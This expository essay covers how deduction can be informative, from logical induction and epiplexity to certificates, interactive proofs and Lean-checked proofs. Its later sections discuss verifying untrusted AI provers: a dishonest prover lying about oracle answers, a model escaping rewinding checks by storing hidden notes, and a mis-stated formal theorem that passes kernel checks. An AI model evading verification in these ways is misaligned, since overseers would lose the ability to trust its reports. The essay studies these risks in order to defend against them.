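Duží (2010), in *The Paradox of Inference and the Non-Triviality of Analytic Information*, explains how deduction can be informative without appealing to impossible situations. She separates empirical information, which concerns the state of the world, from analytic information, which consists of procedures for arriving at truths. "17 × 19 = 323" and "18 × 18 − 1 = 323" carry no empirical information, but they prescribe different calculations and so carry different analytic information. Similarly, the conclusion of a valid argument can provide a new procedure even though the premises already contained its empirical content.

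This explains how someone can learn different things from two logically equivalent sentences. It doesn't explain how much they learn, since procedures can differ in trivial or deep ways. And a person who understands "17 × 19" already has the procedure for working it out but may not know the answer.

In *Two Puzzles About Computation* (2014), the computer scientist Samson Abramsky asks why anybody computes at all. The obvious reason is to gain information, but a program and its input already imply the output. An eminent physicist once pointed out to him that, in Claude Shannon's theory of information, computing can't create information. Abramsky writes that he had no very convincing reply.

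His answer now is that computing turns implicit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Someone with a program for the digits of π has a description that fixes the 87,653rd digit. Running the program gives them the digit itself, but takes steps and memory. Abramsky thinks it begs the question to explain the gain by the steps and memory used, because we first need to know what the computation achieves. He also finds it unclear what counts as "explicit". Going from 3 × 5 to 15 looks like progress, but for someone who wants prime factors, so does going from 15 to 3 × 5. Whether information increases seems to depend on the user, and Abramsky leaves open whether there is an objective measure.

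### Probabilities for claims that logic already settles

Before computing the 87,653rd digit of π, a sensible person might think it 50% likely to be even. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because if one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. A true claim about a digit of π follows from 1 + 1 = 2, or from any other claim, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

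In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) replaced this requirement with one that a limited reasoner can meet. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents is a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. Traders may use any strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits with limited losses.

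Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7" as n grows. If the digits behave as if random, only about one in ten is a 7, so a trader can keep selling these shares indefinitely at an average profit of about 20 cents each. A market that can't be exploited this way must settle on a price near 10 cents, long before anyone has computed the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. For any trader, there are prices at which that trader has nothing to gain by trading, so their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one and sets prices that the combined trader can't exploit.

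*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the rules value shares in a sentence by looking at ways of labeling sentences true or false that respect the meanings of words like "and" and "not". This lets an unprovable sentence keep a price above zero, and it makes the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to $1. If shares paid out only when somebody proved the sentence, their prices would measure provability.

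Garrabrant and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, calling the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it has no way of choosing which questions to work on. It still shows that doubts about mathematics can follow rational rules.

We can also measure how much such doubts shrink. In Shannon's theory, the surprisal of an outcome with probability P is log₂(1/P) bits. This is the same formula as Carnap and Bar-Hillel's INF, but P is now the reasoner's own probability. Suppose a reasoner thinks there is a 50% chance that the 87,653rd digit of π is even. She runs a program that is right 99 times in 100, and it prints "even". By Bayes' theorem, she should now put the probability at 99%.

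| | Her probability for the truth, before and after | Surprisal of the truth, before and after | Change in what she knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit is even | 50%, then 99% | 1 bit, then 0.014 bits | gains 0.986 bits |
| The digit is odd and the program made a mistake | 50%, then 1% | 1 bit, then 6.64 bits | loses 5.64 bits |

If the digit is even, she has gained 0.986 bits about something the definition of π already determined, although in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory she gained nothing. She can't be sure which row she is in, but at 99% confidence her expected gain is 0.99 × 0.986 − 0.01 × 5.64, or about 0.92 bits.

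A complete proof would add only the last 0.014 bits, though it might take far more work than running the program. A friend who is right 99 times in 100 could have given her the same 0.986 bits by telling her the answer. So this measure tracks how far her confidence moved towards the truth, but not how much work the change took or whether she could explain it to anyone else.

### Measures that count the reasoner's resources

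Two proposals from 2026 again take the effort of deduction into account. In *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric*, Qiu, Wang and Xu (2026) define derivation depth as the effort still needed to reach an answer from what a system has already stored. This depth is unrelated to the nesting of temporary assumptions. The same conclusion can therefore take one reasoner more effort than another. Someone who remembers Euler's general result, that no such walk exists when more than two areas have an odd number of bridges, can settle the Königsberg question by counting bridges, while someone who has only the map has to find the argument.

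Storing results takes up space but saves work later, so Qiu and colleagues derive a rule for when an answer comes up often enough to be worth storing. They also show that, under strong conditions, derivation depth roughly tracks the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the stored premises. This connects the effort of deriving something to information in the ordinary technical sense. They don't present derivation depth as a universal measure of proofs or claim that it generally matches proof length or running time.

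Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, are interested in how much structure a reasoner can learn. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which taught itself chess from the rules and a short learning program. It ended up with megabytes of information about the game, none of which counts as new in Shannon's theory. To measure it, they imagine an observer who can spend only a fixed number of computing steps, and who wants the shortest description of some data. The description consists of a program P that assigns probabilities to the data, plus the bits needed to record the data once the program is available:

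total length = length of P + average of log₂(1/P(data))

Among the programs that run within the limit, the one that makes this total smallest divides the information into two parts. The program's length is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that the observer can extract. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, and they look random to that observer even if a simple rule produced them.

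Finzi and colleagues took rows of 64 cells, each on or off, and updated them 48 times by a fixed rule that sets each cell's next state using only the current states of that cell and its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. They made no progress with rule 30. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and the epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally simple and take the same amount of computing to run, so the differences came entirely from what the calculations produced.

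This is good evidence that a deterministic calculation can give a limited observer something to learn. It is weaker evidence about single deductions, because epiplexity is a property of whole bodies of data. A single theorem is a fixed string of symbols, and a short program can print it with probability 1 however hard it was to prove.

### What a verifier has to receive

If deduction gives people different things on different accounts, then a prover has to hand over different things to pass the gain on.

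| Account | What the reasoner was missing | What a verifier must receive |
|---|---|---|
| Hempel | awareness of what the premises imply | a verdict from a source the verifier trusts |
| Logical induction | a well-founded probability | a verdict, and some evidence of how reliable its source is |
| Abramsky | the explicit output | the output |
| Duží | a procedure for reaching the truth | the steps, as a procedure to carry out |
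| Jago | a way to see that a situation is impossible | the steps, each small enough to be obvious |
| Hintikka | an individual to reason about | the auxiliary objects, such as Dan in the family example |
| Dummett | a pattern in what the premises describe | the steps, and a way of looking at the problem that reveals the pattern |
| Wittgenstein, as Koshkin reads him | a concept | the new concepts, with their definitions |

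The steps seem to matter most for deciding whether to accept a conclusion. A verifier can check steps even from a prover nobody trusts, whereas a verdict alone is only as reliable as its source. Qiu and colleagues' measure suggests that how many steps the prover must write out depends on what the verifier has stored. A verifier doesn't need to have thought of writing walks as strings of letters to check Euler's counting, but there might be far more to check without that idea.

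The concepts matter more when the question changes. Suppose Königsberg builds an eighth bridge between two of its four areas. A verifier who had received only the verdict would not know whether it still holds, but one who had followed Euler's argument could redo the count in a minute. A walk with eight crossings has nine letters, and the four areas together need only nine, so the argument no longer rules the walk out. Producing a route would then show that the walk exists.

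## When a conclusion can be checked for less than it cost to derive

If Königsberg's eighth bridge joins areas B and C, then ABACADBCD is a walk that crosses every bridge exactly once. A verifier can confirm this in a minute by ticking off the eight bridges on a map. A prover who knew no method for finding such walks might have tried thousands of the 40,320 possible bridge orders first, but the verifier's work is the same either way, because the answer doesn't include the failed attempts.

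Written proofs save work in a similar way. Hintikka thinks the hard part of a deduction is finding the right individual to bring in, while D'Agostino and Floridi think it is finding the right sentence to suppose. A written proof supplies both. Someone who reads "let Dan be the child of Ben who is Cleo's parent" only has to check whether the family rules apply to Dan. The verifier's work therefore depends on the length of the proof, not on how much searching it took to find.

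The saving can be enormous. With 100 symbols in the premises and conclusion, the bound for a search at depth 3 is 10¹⁶ steps. A written proof that nests three assumptions once has at most eight branches. No branch needs more than about a hundred lines, since it never has to derive the same component sentence twice, so the verifier reads 800 lines or so. (The comparison is a little unfair, because 10¹⁶ is only an upper limit, and some depth-3 proofs nest their assumptions many times over.)

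All this assumes that somebody can write the argument down at a reasonable length, which is easy for some conclusions but may be impossible for others.

### Short certificates

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole published the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1:

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Finding the smaller factor by trying the primes in order takes more than ten million divisions. Checking Cole's answer takes one long multiplication, which consists of 108 single-digit products and some addition. The two factors are a certificate, a piece of evidence that lets a verifier confirm a conclusion quickly.

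A logical formula built from yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not" is satisfiable if some assignment of values to the variables makes it true. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, but a prover who has found one that works can give the verifier its 100 values as a certificate, and the verifier only has to read through the formula once. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its example of how an AI system could prove a hard answer to a person. An assignment can also show that an argument is invalid, by making all the premises true and the conclusion false.

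Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions by how hard it is to answer them and to check the answers. In the definitions of these classes, "quickly" means in polynomial time, the same limit that logical induction sets for its traders.

- **P** contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly.
- **NP** contains the questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that a verifier can check quickly.
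- **coNP** contains the questions whose "no" answers have such certificates.

The question "Is this formula satisfiable?" is in NP. "Is this formula a logical truth?" is in coNP, because one assignment that makes the formula false proves that the answer is no. "Does this number have a factor below a million, other than 1?" is in both classes, because such a factor proves a "yes" and a complete list of the number's prime factors proves a "no". A computer can quickly confirm that each factor on the list is prime.

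Every question in P is also in NP and coNP, because the verifier can ignore the certificate and work out the answer alone. If P equals NP, every question whose "yes" answers are easy to check is also easy to answer. Whether the two classes are equal was still an open problem in December 2026, but most researchers expect that they differ. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that a polynomial-time method for satisfiability would give one for every other question in NP. If P and NP differ, satisfiability has no polynomial-time method, and finding a satisfying assignment is sometimes much harder than checking one.

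AI systems settled a related question in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which the formula is a list of conditions with three alternatives each. According to the hypothesis, any method for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest inputs, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. It gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n and which also counts the satisfying assignments. An internal Claude model discovered the method, and the result has been formalized in the proof assistant Lean.

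These algorithms do not show that P equals NP, because an algorithm's number of steps can grow more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ and still grow faster than every power of n. They also do not help solve actual formulas. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. For any formula that fits in a computer, a certificate is as useful as before.

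A prover has to find a certificate before a verifier can check it. Lechner and colleagues doubt that any AI system will solve the worst cases of such problems. They think a system that appears to do so has probably learned something about the cases that tend to arise in practice. Such a prover could supply certificates for most ordinary questions and fail on a few unusual ones, but the verifier would notice the failures.

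### Logical truths that may have no short proof

A satisfying assignment is short because it describes one situation. A logical truth holds in every situation, and the obvious way to prove this is with a truth table, which soon becomes too long to fill in as the number of variables grows. There is often a much shorter proof, but most researchers think no system of rules provides one for every logical truth.

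A proof system here is any way of writing proofs that a program can check in polynomial time. Suppose some system gave every logical truth a proof whose length grew no faster than a fixed power of the formula's length. Those proofs would be certificates, so the problem of deciding whether a formula is a logical truth would be in NP as well as coNP. Cook's theorem lets us translate every question in coNP into a question about logical truth, so all of coNP would lie inside NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" throughout the argument would also put all of NP inside coNP, so the two classes would be identical.

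So if NP and coNP differ, no such system exists. Whatever rules people choose, there are logical truths whose shortest proofs outgrow every power of their own length. The conjecture that NP and coNP differ is stronger than P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, a computer that could quickly answer any question in NP could answer the opposite question just as quickly, so NP and coNP would be the same. D'Agostino and Floridi describe the stronger conjecture as almost as widely accepted as the weaker one. They add that it makes semantic information look odd, because the premises would contain the conclusion's information, yet often nobody could feasibly show that they do.

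The choice of system still matters a great deal for particular truths. By the pigeonhole principle, n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes with only one in each, and for any given n we can write this as a propositional formula. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the shortest proofs of these formulas grow exponentially with n in resolution, a simple system that many automated provers use. Cook had already found short proofs in a slightly richer system, where we can give a compound statement a new name and reason with that name. As with Dan and the great-aunts, introducing something that the premises didn't mention makes the proof manageable.

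Even an AI prover that could recognise every logical truth could therefore not always write a proof short enough for anyone to read. However, the verifier may not need a written proof.

### Checking at random

The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications to find the product of two n-by-n tables of numbers (matrices), A and B. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a way to test a claimed product C without multiplying A by B. The verifier picks a random list r of n zeros and ones, calculates Br, then A(Br), then Cr, and accepts C if A(Br) equals Cr. This takes three products of a matrix with a list, each of which takes only n² multiplications.

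For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover has written 51 instead of 50. The verifier might pick any of four lists.

| Random list r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
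| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

The test catches a wrong product at least half the time. Suppose C has an error in row i and column j. If every other entry of r is held fixed, changing the jth entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr in row i by the size of the error. That difference can't be zero both before and after the change, so the test misses the error for at most one of the two values. A wrong product therefore passes twenty rounds with a probability of at most about one in a million. The prover must commit to C before learning r, because otherwise it could choose errors that cancel out.

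With n = 10,000, the schoolbook method takes 10¹² multiplications. Twenty rounds of the test take 6 billion, about 170 times fewer. The schoolbook method isn't the fastest, though, and for decades many researchers suspected that very large matrices could be multiplied in about n² operations, hardly more than it takes to write down their entries. Freivalds' test would then have had almost no advantage for large enough matrices. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two very large matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no method can do substantially better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the 111-page preprint and its partly machine-checked proof.

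The advantage of certificates depends on the unproven assumption that P ≠ NP. The advantage of Freivalds' test on very large matrices is based on OpenAI's proof.

The gap between n² and n^2.25 makes no noticeable difference in practice. Twenty rounds of the test take 60n² multiplications. Even with no overhead, a method with exponent 9/4 would need more than that only when the fourth root of n exceeded 60, which means n above about 13 million. Real programs use methods with far less overhead whose operation counts grow faster than n^2.25, and the test is much faster than those methods.

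### Asking a prover questions

Freivalds' test works because random lists tend to expose any wrong product. Most false conclusions are harder to expose this way. For example, a formula that is false under only one of 10³⁰ assignments isn't a logical truth, but it will pass almost any test that tries assignments at random. Interactive proofs solve this problem by making the prover answer a series of questions that turn a single error into one that appears almost everywhere.

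*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the standard definition. A prover and a verifier exchange messages about a claim, and the verifier, who may choose questions at random, then accepts or rejects it. The exchange must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can always get a true claim accepted, and sound, meaning that no prover, however powerful, can get a false claim accepted except with a small probability.

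The best-known example is the sum-check protocol, which dates from around 1990. A prover might claim that the values of g(x, y) = 2xy + y add up to 4 when x and y each run over 0 and 1. This claim is true, since the four values are 0, 1, 0 and 3. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means we keep only the remainder after dividing by 101.

1. The prover sends s₁(X) = 2X + 1 and claims that it equals g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 1 + 3 = 4.
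2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and calculates s₁(37) = 75. The prover now has to show that g(37, 0) + g(37, 1) = 75.
3. The prover sends s₂(Y) = 75Y and claims that it equals g(37, Y). The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 0 + 75 = 75.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 12, and calculates s₂(12) = 900, which leaves 92. Then the verifier works out g(37, 12) directly from the formula. This is also 900, or 92, so the verifier accepts.

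Suppose that the prover falsely claims a total of 5. The true polynomial 2X + 1 would fail the first check, so the prover must send a different one, such as 3X + 1, which gives 1 + 4 = 5. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these two agree only at X = 0. If the verifier picks 37, the false line gives 112, or 11 modulo 101, but the true value is 75. The prover must now defend another false claim, that g(37, 0) + g(37, 1) = 11. It can send 11Y, which passes the check in step 3. But if the verifier then picks 12, 11Y gives 132, or 31 modulo 101, whereas g(37, 12) is 92, so the verifier rejects.

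This prover escapes only if one of the random numbers is 0, which happens just under 2% of the time. In general, if g has n variables, each with an exponent of at most d, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, then:

probability of accepting a false total ≤ nd / p

For the example, this is 2 × 1 / 101, or about 1.98%. A larger prime makes it much smaller. With 100 variables, exponents up to 10 and a prime near 2¹²⁷, the chance of error is below one in 10³⁵. The protocol takes 100 rounds in that case, although the sum has about 10³⁰ terms.

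Sums like this can settle questions of logic. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "not P" with 1 − x, "P and Q" with xy, and "P or Q" with x + y − xy. The formula becomes a polynomial that equals 1 under the assignments that satisfy it and 0 under the others, so the sum of its values is the number of satisfying assignments. (The prime must be larger than that number can be.) For the walker who crossed the Green Bridge or the Honey Bridge and didn't cross the Green, combining the premises with the denial of the conclusion gives

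(x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y)

which equals 0 for all four inputs. The total is 0, so no situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false, and the inference is valid. In the same way, a prover can establish any logical truth by showing that its negation has no satisfying assignments, even if every written proof of it is impossibly long.

Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that the method works for every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP. Shamir's theorem is that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of questions with interactive proofs in which the verifier works in polynomial time.

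### What the prover has to pay

The theorem limits the verifier's work, but not the prover's. To write a correct first message about a formula with 100 variables, the prover may have to add up some 10³⁰ terms, which is as much work as filling in the truth table. So the verifier can check the conclusion with little work only if some prover can do the work of proving it.

Chen and colleagues build on an earlier protocol by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum that limits the computing time of both the prover and the verifier. The earlier protocol applies to a computation laid out as a circuit, a network of simple operations. If the circuit has S operations and its longest chain has D of them, the honest prover's time is at most a power of S. The verifier's time is roughly the length of the input plus D, ignoring logarithmic factors. The verifier saves a lot of time when the circuit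 is wide and shallow, as when a computer does a million short calculations side by side and then combines them. If each operation depends on the one before, D is about as large as S, and the protocol saves the verifier no time.

Cryptography can help with such long chains. The short proofs used on blockchains are secure only against provers with limited computing power, and only if certain mathematical problems are as hard as people think. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) question whether it is wise to rely on such assumptions to supervise AI systems when AI systems are starting to overturn them. Their examples include the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a new, faster attack on a problem behind much of today's encryption. Interactive proofs such as sum-check need no such assumptions.

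One drawback is that they convince only the verifier who takes part, whereas a written proof convinces every reader. Someone who reads the messages afterwards can't tell whether the verifier picked 37 at random after seeing the prover's first message or the two had agreed on it in advance.

### Why the verifier needs an exact question

In the last step of sum-check, the verifier calculated g(37, 12) itself. This ties the exchange to the original question, because the earlier checks only compared the prover's messages with one another. The calculation requires a formula for g that works for inputs like 37 and 12, even though the original question involved only the inputs 0 and 1.

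Many questions people want to ask AI systems have no such formula. Whether a contract is sound depends on what a competent lawyer would think of each passage. We can label each passage with a string of zeros and ones and ask the lawyer about it, but the lawyer has nothing to judge if we replace one of those digits with 37. Chen and colleagues treat human judgment as an oracle, meaning a function that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. A large database, such as the web, can also be an oracle. Computer scientists say that a proof method relativizes if its guarantees hold for every oracle, and IP = PSPACE does not relativize.

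No interactive proof can relativize for every computation. Suppose the final answer depends on all of the oracle's answers, so that changing any one of them would reverse it. A dishonest prover needs to lie about only one, and the verifier can't be confident of catching the lie without checking nearly all of them. Debate, in which two AI provers argue for opposite answers, does relativize, but it assumes one of them is truthful.

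Chen and colleagues avoid this assumption by limiting themselves to robust computations, whose final answer stays the same even if a certain fraction of the oracle's answers change. Suppose an AI system combines 10,000 human judgments, and changing any 10% of them could not alter the result. If the system combined the judgments correctly but reports the wrong result, more than 1,000 of the judgments it used must be wrong. A random sample of 44 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of these. A sample of the same size would be enough for ten million judgments. The verifier also has to check that the system combined the judgments correctly, which interactive proofs can do because that step is exactly defined.

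They argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on one of them is of little use. Where a computation is not robust, they suggest asking several people and taking the majority view. This protects against careless readers, but it doesn't help with the contract. If one bad passage out of 1,000 spoils the contract, the answers about that passage decide the verdict but make up only a thousandth of all the answers, however many people are asked. The verifier would need about 4,600 judgments to find them by random sampling with 99% confidence, compared with 1,000 to read every passage once.

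Guan and colleagues reduce the work needed in the robust case by relying on the ability to save and restore an AI prover's state. The prover first works out the long list of oracle answers it claims to have used. The verifier saves the model's state, asks about one item on the list, restores the saved state, and asks about another. Because the restored model has no record of earlier questions, a dishonest prover can't adapt its answers to them. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes anywhere the verifier does not restore.

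They tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small program that guesses a digit from six visible pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. The computation took a majority vote over many such glimpses of one image, from 256 to about 67 million. Whatever the size of the vote, the verifier needed to consult the oracle only about 76 times for an error probability of about one in a trillion. The prover took about 60 times as long as counting the votes directly would have. The verifier ran faster than direct counting only when there were about seven million glimpses or more.

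The experiment shows how much work the protocol takes, but only in an easy case, because Guan and colleagues chose images on which the vote was lopsided. They also point out that the verifier could have estimated a plain majority from about as many random glimpses without a prover. The protocol would be useful for computations that do something more complicated with the oracle's answers, but they have not yet tested it on one.

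### A person as the verifier

In both of these methods, people only supply judgments, and the verifier is a program that makes no mistakes. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), the verifier is a person, who sometimes makes mistakes. The person asks a language model about one detail at a time, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks pass.

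Suppose that a false claim survives a correctly executed check with a probability of at most q, and that the person executes the check correctly with a probability of at least c. In the worst case every botched check lets the claim through, so:

probability that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c(1 − q)

If the person running Freivalds' test is right 99% of the time, a false claim passes one round with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. Over ten rounds this falls to about 0.1%, but each added round also gives the checker another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Even if the model answers every question properly, a true claim is sure to pass all ten rounds only if the checker makes no mistakes, which happens about 90% of the time.

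Zhang and colleagues use this to compare two ways of checking a matrix product that take the same total effort. They want to accept a false product at most 5% of the time. They assume that a person who multiplies the matrices directly has a 6.2% chance of a slip, which misses that target. Five rounds of Freivalds' test lower the bound on false acceptance to 3.3%, and a correct product still passes at least 91% of the time. The comparison depends on how demanding they assume each task is. When they halve the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication, its error falls to 3.4%, which also meets the target.

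The other main example shows that random checking can take more work than checking everything. An organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts, and has a complete list of requirements, such as that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. If there are 100 requirements and one fails, a random check finds it 1% of the time. To bring the chance of missing it below 5%, the organiser needs 299 random checks. Going through the whole list takes 100 checks and misses nothing. The organiser could do fewer checks by accepting a weaker conclusion, since 44 random checks without a failure are good evidence that at most a tenth of the requirements fail.

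Their experiments used a second language model as the verifier on two sets of difficult exam questions and involved no people. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The whole calculation depends on how reliably a tired person would carry out the checks, which is still a guess.

### Doing the work again

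*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls for problems that match tasks people want AI systems to do and on which a verifier provably can't get a guarantee from an untrusted prover. The contract is close to being such a problem. The verdict on it can depend on any one of a thousand judgments, so the verifier has to redo them all.

Claims that nothing better exists are also hard to check. If an AI system plans a delivery route through fifty towns and claims that no shorter one exists, anyone can add up the distances, but the route itself is no evidence for the claim. Some claims like this have certificates. When all the costs and limits in a plan are linear, so that twice as much of anything costs twice as much, a second list of numbers (the "dual solution") proves that no plan is cheaper. Nobody knows of a short certificate that works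 for every delivery route, and if NP and coNP differ, there isn't one. An interactive proof exists in principle, since the question is in PSPACE, but the honest prover might have to do far more work than it took to find the route.

Some routes may still have a short proof that no other route is better, and a good prover may find it. So a verifier must redo the work only when the prover offers just the conclusion, or when no argument shorter than the search is known. The table applies this to the cases above.

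| Conclusion | What the checker needs | Cost of checking | Must the checker redo the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number has these factors | the factors | one multiplication | no |
| A formula is satisfiable, or an argument is invalid | one assignment | one reading of the formula | no |
| A theorem follows from its axioms | a written proof | the length of the proof | no, unless the proof is as long as the search |
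| One matrix is the product of two others | the claimed product and some random lists | about 3n² multiplications a round | no, but a small chance of error remains |
| A formula is a logical truth, with no short proof known | the exact formula and a prover who answers random questions | about one round for each variable | no, but the prover may have to do exponential work |
| A large, exactly defined calculation gives this result | the same, with the calculation laid out as a circuit | roughly the input's length plus the longest chain of operations | no if the circuit is shallow, yes if it is one long chain and the checker won't rely on cryptography |
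| A robust verdict based on many human judgments | a prover who answers questions, and a random sample of the judgments | a few dozen judgments if the verdict survives changes to 10% of them, plus a check on how the prover combined them | no |
| A verdict that one judgment can reverse, such as that a contract has no bad passage | every judgment | as many judgments as there are passages | yes |
| No shorter delivery route exists | a proof for that particular case, if someone finds one | the length of the proof, or a full search | yes, if nobody finds a short proof and no prover can afford an interactive one |

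## What a machine-checked proof establishes and what people must still check

A person verifying a written proof has to read every step, and some proofs have too many steps for anyone to read. A program can check a formal proof, which is written in a fixed logical language. Mathematicians write and check formal proofs with software called proof assistants. The most popular is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while he worked at Microsoft.

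For years people had to write formal proofs by hand. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, took some 20 years of human labour. AI systems are much faster. On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's last theorem that AI had written in 11 days. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need about 12 years to read it, but people need to read only a few of those lines.

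### From a statement to a verdict

The inference about the walker in Königsberg makes a small example. Let G stand for "she crossed the Green Bridge" and H for "she crossed the Honey Bridge". In Lean, the theorem and its proof can look like this:

```
theorem honey (G H : Prop) (either : G ∨ H) (notGreen : ¬G) : H :=
  Or.elim either (fun g => absurd g notGreen) (fun h => h)
```

The first line is the statement, which introduces G and H, gives the premises "G or H" and "not G", and puts the conclusion, H, after the last colon. The second line is the proof. `Or.elim` is the rule for reasoning by cases, which requires a proof of "G or H" and a way to get to the conclusion from each of G and H. In the part beginning `fun g`, we assume G, which contradicts the premise "not G", and anything follows from a contradiction. In the part beginning `fun h`, we assume H, which is already the conclusion.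 Each `fun` introduces a temporary assumption and discharges it.

Lean treats every proposition as a type, and a proof of the proposition as an object of that type. The kernel is the small program inside Lean that accepts or rejects proofs. It works out the type of the second line piece by piece and accepts the line because its type is H, the type the statement requires. If we swapped the two parts in brackets, `fun h => h` would have to turn a proof of G into a proof of H without changing it. The types would not match, so the kernel would reject the proof.

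Few people write long proofs this way. Most use tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "split into cases" that Lean runs to build the full proof. *ProofBridge* (2025) describes how each tactic settles a goal or replaces it with new ones until no goals remain. A tactic may search through thousands of possibilities and may contain mistakes. This does no harm, because the kernel checks the resulting proof, not the search. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including AI-written code, as "untrusted search".

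A proof can also cite theorems that others have proved. Most Lean projects use Mathlib, a library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

If the kernel accepts a proof and works correctly, the statement follows from Lean's axioms. Second-order arithmetic is a language for whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that a statement in this language can be proved in Lean exactly when it can be proved from the usual axioms of set theory plus the axiom that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sizes. A Lean proof depends on these axioms, though few mathematicians worry that they contradict one another.

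### What a person has to read

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement is the one people intended, so someone has to read the statement and any definitions that affect its meaning.

| Part of the code | Does a person have to read it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the main theorem | yes | the kernel doesn't know what people meant |
| Definitions that the statement relies on | yes, unless they come from a library that experts have vetted | a different definition gives a different theorem |
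| List of axioms | yes, but it usually has only three entries | an extra axiom could assume the conclusion |
| Proofs, tactics and intermediate theorems | no | the kernel checks them |
| Definitions that only the proof uses | no | a bad one may ruin the proof but can't change what the theorem means |

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about such code, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

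1. Does the formal statement match the written theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

### When the formal statement is wrong

Fermat's last theorem concerns positive whole numbers. If n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Buzzard gives this Lean version:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ℕ is the set of natural numbers, and the arrow means "if … then". The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and if a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because people need to be able to write down false statements, but no correct proof of it exists. Requiring a, b and c to be positive would fix it.

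This mistake is fairly harmless, since anyone who tries to prove the statement will get stuck. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is worse, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to recheck the statement. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made such a mistake on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the answer is 0. Karazoupis used this subtraction where the conjecture needs an exact sum, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true.

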